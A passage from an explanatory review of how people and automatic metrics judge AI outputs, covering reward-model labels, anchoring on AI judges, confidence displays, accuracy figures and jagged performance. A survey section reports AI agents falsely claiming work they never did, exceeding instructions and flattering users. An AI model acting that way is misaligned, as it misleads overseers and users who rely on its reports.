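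Testing more images cancels out errors only if they don't consistently favour one model. *Guidance Matters* (2026) describes an error that does favour some models. People tend to like colourful images, so metrics trained on preference labels score bright ones higher. Setting an image generator's guidance scale high tends to produce strongly saturated colours. A developer can therefore raise a model's score by increasing this setting, even if the images get no better in other ways.

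The metric learned its preference for bright colours from people, so a reviewer who glances at two images and picks the more attractive one could make the same mistake. The reviewer would do better to ask a specific question, such as whether the colours suit the scene in the prompt.

Separate scores for separate qualities can help reviewers choose between designs. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) ranked 12 image models on prompt following, perceptual quality and aesthetic quality. The rankings differed, and the model that followed prompts best did not have the best perceptual quality. When people checked the automatic evaluators, they agreed with about 85% of the verdicts on which image followed the prompt better. The aesthetic ranking needs more caution, because people's tastes vary and an automatic evaluator's aesthetic scores depend on its training data.

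Some generated images also have to be factually correct, such as a diagram for a science exam. In *GenExam* (2025), five experts rated 250 such images. The CLIP score, a common measure of how closely an image matches a text, failed to capture whether the images were correct. GPT-5's marks, based on a list of required points, correlated well with the experts' ratings. The list probably helped because a diagram can closely resemble its description and still have a label in the wrong place.

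Metrics can also become outdated. *EPIC* (2026) includes an audit of 227 images that GenEval, an older automatic test, had marked as failures. GPT-5.5 classified 190 of them (84%) as meeting the prompt's requirements. The audit relied on an AI model instead of people, and it didn't cover images that GenEval had passed, so it can't establish the test's overall error rate. But it suggests that checking a few dozen supposed failures is an easy way to find out whether a test still works.

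### Web pages

A screenshot leaves out more of what matters about a web page than about an image, because a page can look finished and still have a button that does nothing. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore had experts compare working versions of AI-generated pages. They collected preferences for 654 pairs and tested whether AI judges could predict them.

The best AI judge, GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts on 70% of pairs, compared with about 85% for human judges. The AI judges mostly worked from code and, if they could process images, screenshots of the pages as they first loaded. An AI agent that could click through the pages agreed with the experts on only 61% of pairs, partly because it made mistakes planning and running its tests. The study used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

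Two human experts gave the same verdict on 65% of pairs without a checklist and 92% with a checklist of yes-or-no tests written for each page. Most of the improvement came from pairs that at least one expert had called a tie. When Li and colleagues left ties out, the experts agreed 91% of the time without a checklist, so the checklist mainly helped them decide whether a difference was large enough to matter.

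But more agreement does not always mean better judgement. If a checklist omits something users care about, reviewers can agree and still be wrong. The equal weights in the drone experiment had the same weakness, because they produced a definite winner that did not necessarily suit the job.

AI judges agree with people more often when the question is narrower. In *InfiniteWeb* (2026), people and GPT-5 agreed 91% of the time on which of two screenshots was closer to a reference design. *WebRISE* (2026) tested visual judgements of web pages, several of them based on a reference page or a sketch. Two people agreed on 85% of 300 cases, and an automatic evaluator agreed with the human majority on 81%. The comparison slightly favours the evaluator, because a majority verdict is more consistent than one person's opinion.

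People's visual judgement is still useful when the task is to copy a page exactly. For *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), 33 people made 7,920 judgements about which of two reconstructions looked more like the original. Objective metrics could measure errors in content and layout, but could not fully measure how those errors combined to affect the page's appearance. For instance, a slightly misplaced heading might be harmless on one page but make another look broken.

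The researchers used the human judgements to fit a formula that predicts which reconstruction people will prefer. People labelled 1,872 comparisons, and the formula scored another 8,128. This is much cheaper than asking people about all 10,000, but the formula can only be trusted on pages similar to those people have judged. If a new model makes a new kind of mistake, someone has to look at its pages before the formula can account for that mistake.

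## What does a score shown beside an output do to the reviewer?

In the studies of images and web pages, people chose between outputs without seeing the automatic metric's scores. A review tool could easily show the score next to each output. Reviewers might then make fewer mistakes, or they might just copy the score. The difference matters most when the reviews are preference labels, because developers train other models on them.

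### From preference labels to a reward model

A reward model is a program that gives each output a number, called its reward, which should be higher for outputs that people like better. To train one, developers collect preference labels on many pairs of outputs. For each pair, the reward model predicts how likely a person is to prefer output A to output B, usually with the formula

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

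where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. If the reviewer chose A, training changes the reward model so that this probability rises. If the reviewer chose B, training lowers it. Developers then use the finished reward model in place of reviewers, to score the outputs of another AI system while it learns. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

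Any habit that reviewers share will end up in the rewards, just as the image metrics came to favour bright colours. Random mistakes can also do a lot of damage. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, trained a simulated robot arm to press a button using labels from a computer that always picked the better movement, then reversed some labels at random. An existing training method succeeded only 16% of the time with 10% of the labels reversed, and 2% with 15% reversed. People would probably do less harm at the same error rate, because their mistakes are mostly on close comparisons, whereas the random reversals affected easy and hard ones alike.

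### Two ways to score a path

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people follow a score when they can see one. Participants watched a delivery vehicle drive around a grid and compared two paths of up to three moves each. The vehicle lost 1 point for an ordinary move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination.

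The researchers scored the paths in two ways. The summed reward is the total number of points the vehicle collected along the path. Regret is the number of points the path threw away, compared with the best the vehicle could have done from its starting square:

regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)],

where V is the highest total the vehicle can still earn from a given square.

A simplified grid shows how the two can disagree. Suppose the destination is six squares east of the start, so the best possible total is 50 − 6 = 44. Path A goes three squares east. Path B goes three squares west and picks up two coins, which the vehicle can collect only once.

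| | Path A (east) | Path B (west, two coins) |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −3 | −3 + 2 = −1 |
| Best that can follow | 50 − 3 = 47 | 50 − 9 = 41 |
| Best final total | 44 | 40 |
| Regret | 44 − 44 = 0 | 44 − 40 = 4 |

Path B has the higher summed reward, but path A is better driving. The formula above predicts that people will choose A 12% of the time if they compare summed rewards, and 98% of the time if they compare regret (with the sign reversed, since less regret is better).

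A developer has to assume one of these before training, and a wrong assumption distorts the rewards. If people choose A because it heads for the destination, but the developer assumes that they compared summed rewards, training can only account for the choice by giving coins a negative reward. Researchers usually look for an assumption that fits people better, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people choose so that their labels would fit the assumption.

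The distinction matters less for most chatbot training, where reviewers compare single answers and don't have to consider later moves. It would matter for an agent that works through many steps, because a reviewer who sees only some of them has to judge both what the agent has achieved and how well placed it is to finish.

### How closely people followed the figure

In the main experiment, 39 people saw each path's summed reward, 43 saw its regret and 42 saw neither. All of them had already driven the vehicle, learned what earned and lost points, and seen both statistics while practising. The researchers asked them "Which shows better behavior?" and did not tell anyone to use the statistics.

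| Statistic | Choices that matched it, no figure shown | Choices that matched it, figure shown |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |

Both figures had a large effect, although about a quarter of the choices still didn't match the figure on the screen.

Some of the increase may be due to the paths, because the groups did not label the same pairs. Pairs in which one vehicle reached the destination or a sheep within three moves made up 21% of the total for the group without a figure, 46% for the summed-reward group and 41% for the regret group. The summed rewards in these pairs usually differ by about 50 points, so people probably agree with the summed rewards more often, whether or not they can see them.

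In a follow-up, every group labelled the same 500 pairs with no figure on the screen. The researchers taught ten people to work out the summed reward and asked them which path had the higher "score so far". Their choices matched the summed reward 75.5% of the time, compared with 53.7% for ten people without this training. So people who only saw the summed reward in the main experiment followed it about as often as people who were trained and asked to apply it, though the two experiments used different pairs.

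People will also apply a rule that they only partly accept. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, people in the trained group gave an average answer of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained to use regret gave an average of 6.3 for their own rule.

Even the wording of the question can change the labels people give. In another experiment, with nine people per group, choices matched the summed reward 65% of the time when people were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", compared with 55% when they were asked "Which path do you prefer?". Asking about better decision-making did not make choices match regret more closely, perhaps because people were already judging the paths by regret.

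Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also learned a reward function from each set of labels in the main experiment, had a simulated vehicle drive to maximise it, and scored the driving by the original points. Labels from people who saw the summed reward led to near-perfect driving more often than labels from people who saw no score, except with the largest training set, where the two tied. The results for regret were similar.

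Labels can follow a statistic closely and still train a poor reward function, as happened when people were trained to use the summed reward. Adding a constant c to the reward for every move adds 3c to every three-move path, so comparing such paths can't reveal c. But if c is large enough to make every move's reward positive, the vehicle gets the most reward by driving around forever. Only pairs in which one path ends early can determine c, and the follow-up contained few of them. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, the driving improved.

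### What happens when the score is only an estimate

The improvement in the main experiment depended on the figure being correct. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wrote the points system, calculated the figure from it, and judged the vehicle's driving by the same system, so a label that followed the figure contained accurate information about the goal. Developers who collect preference labels don't have such a system. If they did, they could train on it directly instead of collecting labels. The paper therefore describes this experiment as a proof of concept.

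A real review tool would have to show an estimate, such as the score from an existing reward model. Suppose that score is too high for long summaries. Reviewers who follow it will overrate them too, and a reward model trained on their labels will have the same fault. The company might then check the old score against the new labels, find that they agree more than before, and conclude that the score is reliable.

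People don't always follow a score, though. Cao and colleagues showed five volunteers pairs of animations in which a simulated robot arm opened a window, with the total reward printed above each. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers preferred the movement with the lower score, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

This is much weaker evidence than the vehicle experiment. Cao and colleagues do not report how many choices went against the score, and they had no group working without it. They meant the score as a tiebreaker, so the volunteers may have ignored it when one movement looked clearly better and relied on it otherwise. The two results are also compatible. The vehicle's drivers had learned a points system, and the figure saved them the arithmetic. Viewers who see a clumsy movement have an obvious reason to disagree with its score.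 Reviewers may override a score more readily when they can see what is wrong with the output, but neither study tested this.

A developer can also use a rough score without showing it to reviewers. In the training method that Cao and colleagues propose, the total reward is

r = r₀ + r′,

where r₀ is a score the developer already has, such as the distance between the robot's hand and the object, and r′ is a correction learned from preference labels. The correction can be large. When the researchers reversed the sign of r₀, so that good movements scored badly, the arm still learned to press the button every time. It was slower to learn to unlock a door than an arm trained without any prior score, so a bad score still had a cost. The labels in these tests came from a computer. With human labels, the method needs reviewers who disagree with r₀ when it is wrong, which is a good reason to hide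 r₀ from them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

Many companies now use an AI judge and ask people to check its verdicts. The danger is anchoring, the tendency of people to keep their judgement close to the first number or answer they see. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, argues that reviewers who see the judge's verdict before forming their own opinion tend to approve it even when it is wrong, especially if they are short of time.

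A small calculation shows what is lost. Suppose a reviewer picks the better of two summaries 80% of the time, an AI judge does so 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%

of pairs, and when they agree they will be right 92% of the time (0.60/0.65). The other 35% are the pairs that deserve a second look. A reviewer who copies the judge will agree with it on every pair and be right 75% of the time, and nobody will know which pairs to look at again.

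*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) measured how readily people give up a correct answer when shown an AI's suggested answer, rather than a judge's score. In the study, 108 people each answered 20 questions about meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing the AI's suggestion without any explanation.

| Answer alone → answer after the suggestion | AI was wrong | AI was right |
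|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 109 | 1,131 |
| Right → wrong | 94 | 62 |
| Wrong → right | 19 | 200 |
| Wrong → wrong | 264 | 281 |

People abandoned 46% of their correct answers (94 of 203) when the AI was wrong, but only 5% when it was right, so people changing their minds on their own can explain very little of the difference. But the questions the AI got wrong were also harder for people, who may have been less sure of those answers and more willing to change them.

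Overall, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 65% to 68%. But the AI was right on 77.5% of the questions, so people would have done better by accepting every suggestion. They followed too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many right ones.

A judge's score could influence a reviewer less than a suggested answer would, because "6 out of 10" leaves more room to disagree than "choose the lentils" does. But a score also gives the reviewer less to check, which could make it harder to dispute.

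These people had all formed an opinion before they saw the suggestion, and many gave it up anyway. Asking reviewers to judge first is therefore not enough if they can then change their answer and the tool keeps only the final version. The tool should save the first label for training a reward model or testing the AI judge. If the purpose is to catch faulty programs, the revised answer may be more useful, since the suggestions led people to correct 200 mistakes.

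Dietz points out that reviewers working without help get tired, miss details and change their standards as they go, and that a single mark for a long answer is hard to give and hard to interpret. Her prototype therefore divides the work between the reviewer and an AI model. The reviewer reads some answers, with the names of the systems hidden, and notes what a good answer must contain or avoid. For a question about avocado farming in Mexico, one note concerns the crime that followed the crop's popularity. The model rewrites the note as a clear question and looks for matching passages in all the answers. The reviewer can check the matches and revise the question before any scores count. The paper doesn't test the tool against ordinary labelling, so how much it reduces anchoring is unknown. Reviewers could still be anchored by the answers they read first, so Dietz recommends a random order.

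### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

Some AI systems display their confidence in a particular output, as distinct from the model's overall accuracy. A confidence figure is calibrated if outputs marked 90% are correct 90% of the time. If it isn't calibrated, reviewers who take it at face value can make the wrong decision. With the penalties used earlier (10 points for accepting a faulty program and 1 for rejecting a sound one), a reviewer should accept only programs with at least a 91% chance of being sound. If a model marks programs 95% but only 80% of them are sound, a reviewer who trusts the figure will accept them and lose an average of 0.2 × 10 = 2 points on each, while rejecting them would lose 0.8.

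A long answer can contain both solid and doubtful claims, so a single score may hide the part that needs checking. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail in showing uncertainty. In the study, 192 people received eight difficult medical questions with answers from an AI model, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third saw doubtful words shaded red, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty. Everyone could click on links or search the web before deciding.

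| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 34.2% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | no reliable change | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 66.9% | 24.7% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | no reliable change | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, which is the opposite of what a designer would want from a warning. Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the benefit and harm cancelled out. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same increase would have raised accuracy by almost five points (0.9 × 5.9 − 0.1 × 5.6), but only because people trusted the AI more in general. The shading would still not have helped them find its mistakes.

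The diagram of arguments reduced checking. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those who saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less. They may have felt that the checking was already done. The reduction was partly appropriate, since they searched about twice as often when the AI was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%). They were also less confident in their own answers, which could be an improvement, because people who saw no uncertainty rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 but got a third of the questions wrong.

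The comparison can't isolate the effect of the level of detail, because Villavicencio and colleagues used a different picture for each level and did not calculate all the uncertainties in the same way. They got the percentages for whole answers and arguments by asking the model how sure it was, and based the shading on the probability the model had given to each word. A word can get a low probability just because several synonyms would fit, and every word of a false claim can get a high one. The researchers also deliberately kept cases in which the model was confident and wrong, since current methods often produce them, and no display could have warned people about those cases.

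Chen and colleagues report a better result, with accuracy improving significantly in a group that saw the AI's confidence beside its suggestion. But the group had only 18 people, and they had already answered each question twice before they saw the display, which compared the AI's confidence with their own. The study therefore can't separate the effect of seeing the AI's confidence from the effect of thinking about one's own.

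### A band around a forecast

Hospital staff who plan nurses' shifts were less confident when they saw the uncertainty in an AI's forecasts. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 staff, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants, used three versions of a planning tool. Each version forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. One showed a plain line, another added a shaded band for the range of likely values, and the third added a view of how past forecasts had turned out.

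| Version | Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | Finding days that needed action (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Line only | 5.00 | 0.96 |
| Line and band | 3.94 | 0.94 |
| Line, band and past forecasts | 4.44 | 0.94 |

The score in the last column falls if a person misses a day or names a wrong one. People found the right days just as well with the band, but they felt less sure. Feeling less sure would be reasonable if they had understood how uncertain the forecasts were, but most had not. When the researchers asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, the scores were only 0.28 to 0.50, even though an information button explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

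The band may have affected decisions more than the table suggests. The tool already highlighted the days that needed action, so people could find them without reading the forecast. Views of past forecasts might help restore confidence, but the difference between the last two versions was not statistically reliable. The version with past forecasts also always came last, after people had practised with the others.

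Text beside an output can also draw attention away from the output. In another part of the study, the tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. Rollwagen and colleagues tracked eye movements and found that the reasons reduced the typical share of time people spent looking at the plan from 71% to 64%. People accepted about as many changes with reasons (4.5) as without them (4.4).

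### Learning to correct a confidence figure

A reviewer who uses the same tool every day might learn that it is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, saw which colour the AI picked as more common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. They were told immediately whether their judgement was correct. The AI was right half the time. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

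The researchers distorted the confidence score differently for each of four groups. For example, the overconfident AI's score was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong, so people had to learn to distrust answers with scores below about 75%.

| Confidence figure | Correct in rounds 1–10 | Correct in rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
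| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

By the end, people did as well with a figure that was consistently too high or too low as with an undistorted one. But 44% of people shown the reversed figure were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple model. If the AI states a confidence c, a person treats the chance that it is right as v, where

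log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to the stated confidence. After each round, both change in proportion to the error g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people treated a stated 50% as about 65%. To adjust for a figure that is too high, people mainly need a lower b. To adjust for a reversed figure, they need a negative w. Among those who learned that the figure was reversed, w fell to about −2.2. Among those who didn't, w ended near zero, which means they had stopped using the figure.

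The experiment made learning unusually easy, because every judgement got immediate feedback and, with the figures Li and Steyvers used, a perfect judge could have been right 97% of the time. In practice, a reviewer who rejects a program may never find out whether it was sound, and a fault in an accepted program may take weeks to appear. By then, the model may have been replaced by one whose confidence is wrong in a different way.

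A company that collects the outcomes can correct the figure so that reviewers don't have to. If 150 of 200 programs marked 90% turn out to be sound, the tool can show 75% instead, with a margin of about six points either way. This fixes a figure that is consistently too high or too low, or even one that is higher for faulty programs than for sound ones. It can't help if the figure is unrelated to whether a program is sound, because the corrected figure would then be the same for every program.

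## Do people judge an AI model by its reported accuracy or by the cases they have seen?

A confidence figure describes one output. For a whole model, people usually have its stated accuracy, the share of correct answers its developer reports from a test. After using the model for a while, they also have its observed accuracy, the share of answers it got right in the cases they saw. The two can differ by chance or because those cases are unlike the ones in the test.

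### Two accuracy figures

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked people to predict whether someone at a real speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants read about the pair, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. In the first experiment, 1,994 people did this for 40 dates. Some read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and others read no figure, but everyone saw the same model predictions. After 20 dates, a screen showed participants how often they had been right and how often the model had, which was always 80%.

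Stated accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. The effect was modest before the feedback screen and smaller, though still present, afterwards. According to the summary of these results in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), people's final answers matched the model's about 75% of the time when they saw no accuracy figure or one of 60% or 70%, and about 80% of the time when the figure was 90% or 95%.

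Yin and colleagues then varied the observed accuracy. Stated accuracy still had an effect when the feedback screen showed 100%, but it had little or no effect when the screen showed 55%. In a third experiment, observed accuracy changed people's trust whatever the stated accuracy was.

Participants never learned which predictions were right, so the "observed accuracy" they saw was also a summary number. The experiments compared an accuracy figure from a large test with one from 20 recent cases, so they can't show how people react to seeing individual mistakes.

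Seeing a model's results on 20 cases should sometimes barely change a person's estimate of its accuracy. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 people. A model that was correct for 450 of them and then for 16 of 20 more has been right 466 times out of 520, or 89.6%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time, so a score of 80% is no reason to abandon the original figure. But it will get 11 or fewer right less than once in 10,000 sets of 20. People who ignored the stated accuracy after seeing a model get 11 of 20 right, or 55%, were probably right to conclude that the original test no longer described its performance.

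In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) used the same task to test the separate effects of stated accuracy (60% or 90%), observed accuracy (55% or 95%) and the model's confidence in each prediction (low or high). They randomly assigned 1,224 people to the eight combinations. The table shows how much the higher level of each factor raised four measures of trust after the feedback screen, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

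| Measure of trust | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that a prediction is right | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Agreeing with the model | 0.15 | 0.35 | no reliable effect |
| Switching to the model's answer | 0.19 | 0.75 | no reliable effect |
| Self-reported trust | 0.10 (not reliable) | 0.77 | no reliable effect |

Observed accuracy influenced what people did much more than stated accuracy did. A high stated accuracy made people switch more often only if the observed accuracy was also high. The confidence figure changed what people believed about a prediction but not whether they followed it, possibly because they gave their estimates on the same 0-to-1 scale as the figure and anchored on it.

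In the second half, every group saw the same 20 predictions, of which 16 (80%) were right, so the 55% figure in the feedback was much too low and the 95% figure too high. People's own first answers were right only 63% of the time in that half, so those who stopped following the model after seeing the 55% figure gave up correct answers.

### Explaining 75% by analogy

People may make little use of stated accuracy because they lack an intuitive sense of what the percentage means. A study by He and colleagues tested this with 281 people, who decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75% accurate. A third read the same figure with a comparison to something about as reliable, such as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or a Covid vaccine.

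Neither the figure nor the analogy significantly changed how often people followed the advice. Final decisions were correct 54% of the time with advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with the analogy. The system was right on seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. In a second study, 248 people each saw analogies from different fields, and these also did not help them tell when to follow the system.

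He et al. suspect that people overestimated their own ability. In a pilot study, people without advice got only 43% of the applications right. The analogies also brought unrelated opinions into people's judgments of the system. One participant distrusted it because they distrusted weather forecasts.

Because 75% is an overall rate, even people who understood it perfectly could use it only to justify following the system in general, and only if they knew they would do worse alone. The lack of any effect also fits the speed-dating results, where stated accuracies of 60% and 70% made no difference.

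### Fifteen skin lesions

A developer could instead introduce a model with examples of its work or a warning about its limits. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Participants saw 15 predictions from a real system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a reliability score (how closely the image resembled the system's training data) and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who best estimated the system's accuracy could earn a bonus.

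Ventura and colleagues told everyone how accurate the system was overall and randomly assigned each person to one of five introductions. The most detailed introduction showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could change the prediction a lot. The table gives average ratings calculated from the published statistical models. "Trust" combines the ratings of trust and trustworthiness, which were almost identical.

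| Introduction | Trust | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 67 | 69 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 | 73 |
| One of each | 71 | 72 |
| One of each, plus the system's limitations | 73 | 75 |

The choice of examples made no reliable difference. People who saw two confident predictions trusted the system about as much as people who saw two unconfident ones. People who read the introduction with limitations trusted the system more than those who read the one without examples. Perhaps they took the warning as a sign of honesty, or felt better informed. Higher trust improves calibration (the match between people's ratings and the system's performance) only if people trusted the system too little before. Whether the warning improved calibration therefore depended on how performance was measured. Calibration differed significantly between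 the two groups on three of six performance measures for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy.

Participants also saw one of five sets of cases, and the system did better on some sets than on others. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident wrong one and some predictions whose scores conflicted. The set participants saw explained 6.4% of the variation in trust and 6.8% of the variation in estimated accuracy. Adding the introduction explained about five more percentage points of each.

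Ventura and colleagues found that the set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration for trust and 33% for estimated accuracy, while the introduction explained about 3%. They conclude that people noticed differences in quality between the sets, and that the cases mattered more than the introduction. But the way calibration is calculated could produce much of this result. If the system is 70% accurate on one set and 90% accurate on another, and everybody rates it 70 on both, the ratings are exactly right for the first set and 20 points off for the second. The set then explains all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody noticed a difference. The sets explained 6% to 7% of the variation in the original ratings, which is better evidence of what people noticed.

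Even that may have little to do with whether the predictions were correct. Only the researchers knew the true diagnoses, so participants had to guess the system's quality from the photographs and the scores. That is probably also why they showed no sign of becoming better calibrated over the 15 cases. The study shows that people learn little about a model's accuracy from seeing cases without the answers, at least when they can't diagnose the cases themselves.

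### Mistakes on easy and hard tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description, and saw which attempts were wrong. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

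Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it succeeded. A computer picked a random price, and participants paid that price only if they had bid at least as much. Because their bids did not affect the price, their best strategy was to bid what the chance was worth to them.

| Failures seen | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate seen |
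|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 in 10 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 in 10 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the 50-cent reward multiplied by the success rate in the demonstration. By that standard, bids should have fallen by 20 cents between the first and last rows, but they fell by only six. People were probably right not to match their bids exactly to the success rate, because they had to write the descriptions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their own skill. Still, they seem to have given too little weight to the number of failures.

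Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, since a tool that fails at easy things seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, not a significant difference. They suggest that both patterns were equally easy to notice, so people could predict the tool about as well in either case. Comparing average bids also can't show whether people lowered their bids only for the kind of diagram the tool had failed on, which would have been the most sensible response.

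### Failures people have experienced

Users of AI agents often see agents fail firsthand. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a survey of 73 experienced users. Each person read short scenarios of five of 23 kinds of failure. These kinds included an agent reporting work it never did and an agent running without making progress. Participants said whether they had experienced each kind, then rated from 1 to 5 how serious it was and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent again.

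Of the survey's 365 ratings, 187 were of failures the person had experienced, 114 were of failures they had not experienced but thought plausible, and 64 were of failures they thought implausible. People rated plausible failures 0.60 points more serious than failures they had experienced, after allowing for differences between people and between kinds of failure. They were also 0.87 points less willing to delegate again after a plausible failure.

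Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description–experience gap, but the resemblance is loose. That gap comes mostly from events people have rarely or never encountered, and these users had encountered the failure. A better explanation is that experienced users know how to fix the damage. One participant discarded an agent's unwanted changes, redid the repair by hand and still called the failure only slightly serious.

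The survey can't show that experience made failures seem less serious, because nobody assigned people to experience them. Someone whose agent leaked customer records may have stopped using agents, and the survey recruited only people who still used them often. People may also have had different events in mind. Someone who has seen an agent exceed its instructions may remember an extra file, while someone who hasn't may imagine a deleted database. Users can also report only the failures they noticed, and they may have caught these before much harm was done.

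Another problem is that people don't always recall the failures they have experienced. When Mittal and colleagues first asked for an example without giving any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 people described a specific failure of this type. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it. An experiment could avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning people either to work with an agent that fails in a particular way or to read an account of the same failure.

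### What an average hides

The speed-dating and loan experiments gave people one accuracy figure for all cases. But AI models are often "jagged", meaning they do well on one task and badly on another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) explains mathematically why an average can mislead users of such models.

He places all possible tasks along a line. The AI model knows the right answers at scattered points and estimates the answers in between, so its errors are largest in the middle of wide gaps. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans. The average span under that person's feet is therefore

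0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres.

Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. If the known points are scattered at random, averaging λ per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Gans uses expected squared error, which averages X/6 across a gap of length X. A user's expected squared error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) from weighting every gap equally. Doubling the number of known points halves both figures, so the AI model improves but stays just as uneven.

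The doubling applies only if a test counts wide and narrow gaps equally. A test with the same mix of tasks as its users have would give the right average for those users. They still couldn't tell from that average which tasks are risky, which can be useful to know in itself.

Suppose a generator writes web forms and database scripts in equal numbers, and fails on 1% of the forms and 15% of the scripts, so its average failure rate is 8%. The table uses the earlier penalties of 10 points for accepting a faulty program and 1 point for rejecting a sound one.

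| | Failure rate | Average loss from accepting | Average loss from rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web forms | 1% | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Database scripts | 15% | 1.50 | 0.85 |
| Both together | 8% | 0.80 | 0.92 |

As before, a reviewer who knows only the average should accept everything, for a loss of 0.80 points per program. A reviewer who knows both rates should accept the forms and reject the scripts, which reduces the loss by 40% with the same generator, to (0.10 + 0.85)/2, or about 0.48 points per program.

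The average also changes with the mix of work. For a team that needs nine scripts for every form, the same generator would fail 13.6% of the time (0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 1%). The team would see about 86% accuracy instead of the stated 92%, even though the developer measured both failure rates correctly.

### Saying where a model fails

A review tool could give the reviewer those separate rates in sentences such as "this generator fails on 15% of database scripts". Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) call such sentences behaviour descriptions in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They fall between a summary and an example because they give a number for a recognisable kind of case.

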